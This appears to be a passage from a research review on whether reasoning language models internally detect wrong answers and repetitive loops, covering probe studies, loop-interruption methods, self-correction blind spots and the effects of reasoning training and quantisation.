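Reasoning models often reach an answer, express doubt about it and continue, so a single trace can contain several answers on which to test a probe. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and QwQ-32B. They split each trace wherever the model changed course, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answer in each part, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the part.

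The AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distillation on contest mathematics. A probe for the Llama 8B distillation transferred between two mathematics collections with almost no loss in performance, but its AUROC fell from 0.82 on school mathematics to 0.56 on logic puzzles. The signal was much weaker in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so training on long reasoning probably strengthened it.

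Larger models also tended to give clearer signals. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The probe scored 0.157 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 on Qwen3-14B, so it was still informative on the smaller model.

### Signs that a model is stuck

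A model should be able to detect repetition more easily than a wrong answer, because the repeated text is in its context, while the facts needed to show that an answer is wrong often aren't.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, split the reasoning traces of three DeepSeek-R1 distillations into paragraphs and used a separate text-comparison model to mark any that were nearly identical to an earlier one. Under greedy decoding, the marked paragraphs contained over 55% of the tokens on GPQA Diamond. The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each model to detect such paragraphs from the activations at the blank line after each one. On new problems, the classifier for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation classified 78% to 94% of paragraphs correctly.

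Their software uses the classifier to interrupt useless repetition:

1. It checks each paragraph as the model finishes it.
2. After two flagged paragraphs in a row, it cuts the text at that point.
3. It adds a prompt to continue and gives the model a limited number of tokens to finish.

On GPQA Diamond with greedy decoding, this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's average output from 12,974 tokens to 6,027 and lowered its accuracy from 45.0% to 42.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's output fell from 23,449 tokens to 10,004, and its accuracy dropped by one point. So more than half of the original text had contributed very little to accuracy. Some answers started looping again after the cut.

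The classifier doesn't establish that the models are "self-aware" when they are stuck, as Xie and colleagues claim. Another program supplied its training labels, and nothing in the experiment shows that the models' later layers use the pattern the classifier detects. The labels also mark every paragraph after the start of a loop as useless, so the classifier could partly rely on how late a paragraph comes. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe can estimate how far through a trace the model is, though less well in long traces.

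Duan and colleagues found an even sharper difference between looping and normal activations. On LoopBench, their set of loop-prone problems, simple classifiers told the two apart with about 99% accuracy in two models. As a loop continued, each word's activations became almost identical from one repetition to the next.

The researchers also looked at what happens before the exact repetition by sorting the sentences of a looping trace into 200 groups by their activations and following the order in which the groups appeared. In the example they show, the model was already cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied, so it had begun repeating ideas before it repeated words, as happens in a doom loop.

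To turn this into a warning, they gave each sentence a score x for how much its activations resembled a loop, and kept a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal text. If r is 0.5 and four sentences score 0.2, 1.5, 1.2 and −0.4, the total after each sentence is 0, 1.0, 1.7 and 0.8. The alarm goes off only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

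Under greedy decoding, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops across eight models, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition began. It also went off in 24% to 34% of answers that never looped. If 50 of every 1,000 answers looped, the version for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation would catch 37 of them and raise 228 false alarms. De Negri and colleagues got no useful warning from confidence or repeated words, so activations may give earlier warning than those signals. However, the LoopBench problems tend to cause loops in a way that ordinary prompts don't.

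Some of the activity that makes a loop detectable could also be what continues it, because an attention head that copies earlier text must first find the match. In that case, the network uses its information about the repetition to predict more repetition.

### What happens when a model rereads its answer

In intrinsic self-correction, a model corrects its answer without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains why this is the fairest test of whether a model can act on its own information. If a calculator or a person points out the error, an improved answer doesn't show that the model could have found the error alone.

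*Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises studies from around 2024 that found models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Those findings mostly concern models that were not trained in long reasoning, so they no longer describe language models in general.

Comparing a model's scores before and after it reviews its work can also mislead. A model may run out of tokens before stating its answer, then state it during the review, which raises its score although its reasoning hasn't changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer in small and mid-sized models, and found that almost all of the change in accuracy came from whether software could extract an answer.

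The share of errors that a model corrects is hard to compare across models, because they fail on different problems. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger DeepSeek model only 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model had answered 94% of 500 problems correctly, so its rate is based on about 30 errors, probably on the hardest problems. A Claude model identified only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so a model can replace a wrong answer without first reporting that it is wrong.

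Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoids this problem by giving every model the same errors. In one version of each test, the error appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears in the model's own unfinished reply, as if the model had written it. For example, when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model corrected the mistake, but when the same answer was in its own reply, it simply ended its turn. The gap between the two versions is the blind spot:

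blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own text rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 36.3% of cases after an error in its own text and 55.6% after the same error in the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.363 / 0.556, or 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's.

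Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without changing the weights. Tsui also measured the average difference between activations after the model's own error and after the user's, then removed some of that difference at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models generally corrected errors more often, while a random change of the same size usually had little effect. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that an internal difference affects what the model writes.

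The blind spot is large for errors that Tsui inserted but much smaller for natural errors. When models' own uncorrected errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, so most natural errors are not clear cases of a model failing to correct an error it could have fixed.

### Reasoning training and model size

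Ordinary chat training data rarely includes examples of self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" and found none in a typical example from the ordinary sets, but 170 in a typical example from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The next table compares two ordinary Llama models with their DeepSeek-R1 distillations. A negative blind spot means the model recovered slightly more often from errors in its own text than from errors in text from another source.

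| Model | One-step questions | School mathematics | Real errors from model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 8B | 49% | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 70B | 11% | −3% | −5% |

On both mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model had a smaller blind spot than the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, so training mattered more than size there. Size still affected the results. On the real errors, the small reasoning model reached the right answer 49% of the time after an error in its own text, compared with 66% for the large one. The small model's blind spot was near zero because it failed about equally often wherever the error appeared.

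*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also inserted errors into partly finished solutions. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% in larger models other than DeepSeek-R1, which was the only model without a meaningful drop. Every model recovered at least sometimes, including the smallest, which had 7 billion parameters.

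### When checking becomes the loop

Training a model to check its work doesn't ensure that it will find its mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in each reasoning trace with what came after it. In most tests, under 2% of the later reflections replaced a wrong answer with the right one, so the final score depended mainly on the first answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems, where they reached an answer sooner, than on hard ones.

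Some of this reflection is unnecessary even by the model's internal signals. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as their probe rated an answer highly enough, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information efficiently. However, the probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it had training on when to stop that the model lacked.

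On LoopBench, reasoning models repeated whole sentences far more often than ordinary instruction-following models of the same family and size.

| Family and size | Instruction-following model | DeepSeek-R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.6% | 36.0% |

Longer outputs give reasoning models more chances to loop, and the pairs may differ in other parts of their training. But the text before the loops suggests that checking also contributes to them. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 normal answers and found that the frequency of words such as "But" and "Wait", and the model's attention to them, peaked just before exact repetition began. Before a loop, the model typically writes that it can't solve the problem but might try again. The new attempt fails at the same step, and the phrase that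 introduced it becomes part of the loop.

The word that helped ordinary models detect an inserted error can therefore also mark the start of a loop. Those models could correct the error once they rechecked their work, but in a loop, rechecking produces nothing new, either because the step is too hard or because, as in some doom loops, the model can't recall the fact it needs. The hesitation words may be a symptom of this difficulty more than its cause, although penalising them did help the 3-bit models that Lotfi and colleagues tested.

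The clearest case of a model detecting a loop but failing to escape it is the largest Gemma 4 model's doom loop over *The Wire*. The model wrote "I am looping" and continued to loop, even though those words were part of the input to every later step.

### What a loop can and can't prove

When a model loops, no check has stopped the output, but the network may still hold information about the problem. With the same weights, a model can loop under greedy decoding and finish under sampling, or correct an error only after someone adds "Wait". These small changes would make no difference if the weights lacked that information.

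The absence of loops also doesn't show that a model checks whether its statements are true. With a larger model or a higher temperature, invented answers often replace repeated ones, and no internal check stops those either.

The evidence better supports the view that models loop because they don't use information they have than the view that they lack the information, but this support is limited. Probes find some information about correctness in models of every size tested, and very clear information about repetition. Only a few experiments show that an internal signal affects correction. One of them, Tsui's change to the activations, covers two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kirin tried several ways of using a correctness signal to improve the 2.6-billion-parameter model's answers, and none worked.

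The sceptical view is closer to the truth for small models, which have weaker correctness signals and recover from fewer inserted errors. When a small model loops on a problem it can't solve, the network may not contain a correct answer for a better check to find. This depends on the task, since the same model can detect and fix errors in easier work.

Whether a quantised model checks its output depends on how much damage the rounding did. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three 4-bit models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Linear probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. The benchmarks supplied the answers, so the probes may have benefited from differences in style. The highest scores on natural text came when the prompt contained the relevant facts. The test still shows that 4-bit rounding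 leaves plenty of usable information in the activations.

At 2 bits, some models become much worse at judging whether a simple statement is true. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested models on statements such as "The city of X is in Y". Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time at full precision, while its two 2-bit copies were right 85% and 68% of the time. On statements containing "not", the worse copy scored 49%, about the same as guessing, and the better one scored 92%. A 2-bit Llama-3.1-70B stayed within about two points of its full-precision original on both kinds of statement.

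In the collapsed 2-bit copies that Zhou and colleagues examined, the correct answer never gained probability at any layer, so the network no longer computes the answer that a check would need. This finding can't be extended to full-precision models that loop, or even to all 2-bit models.
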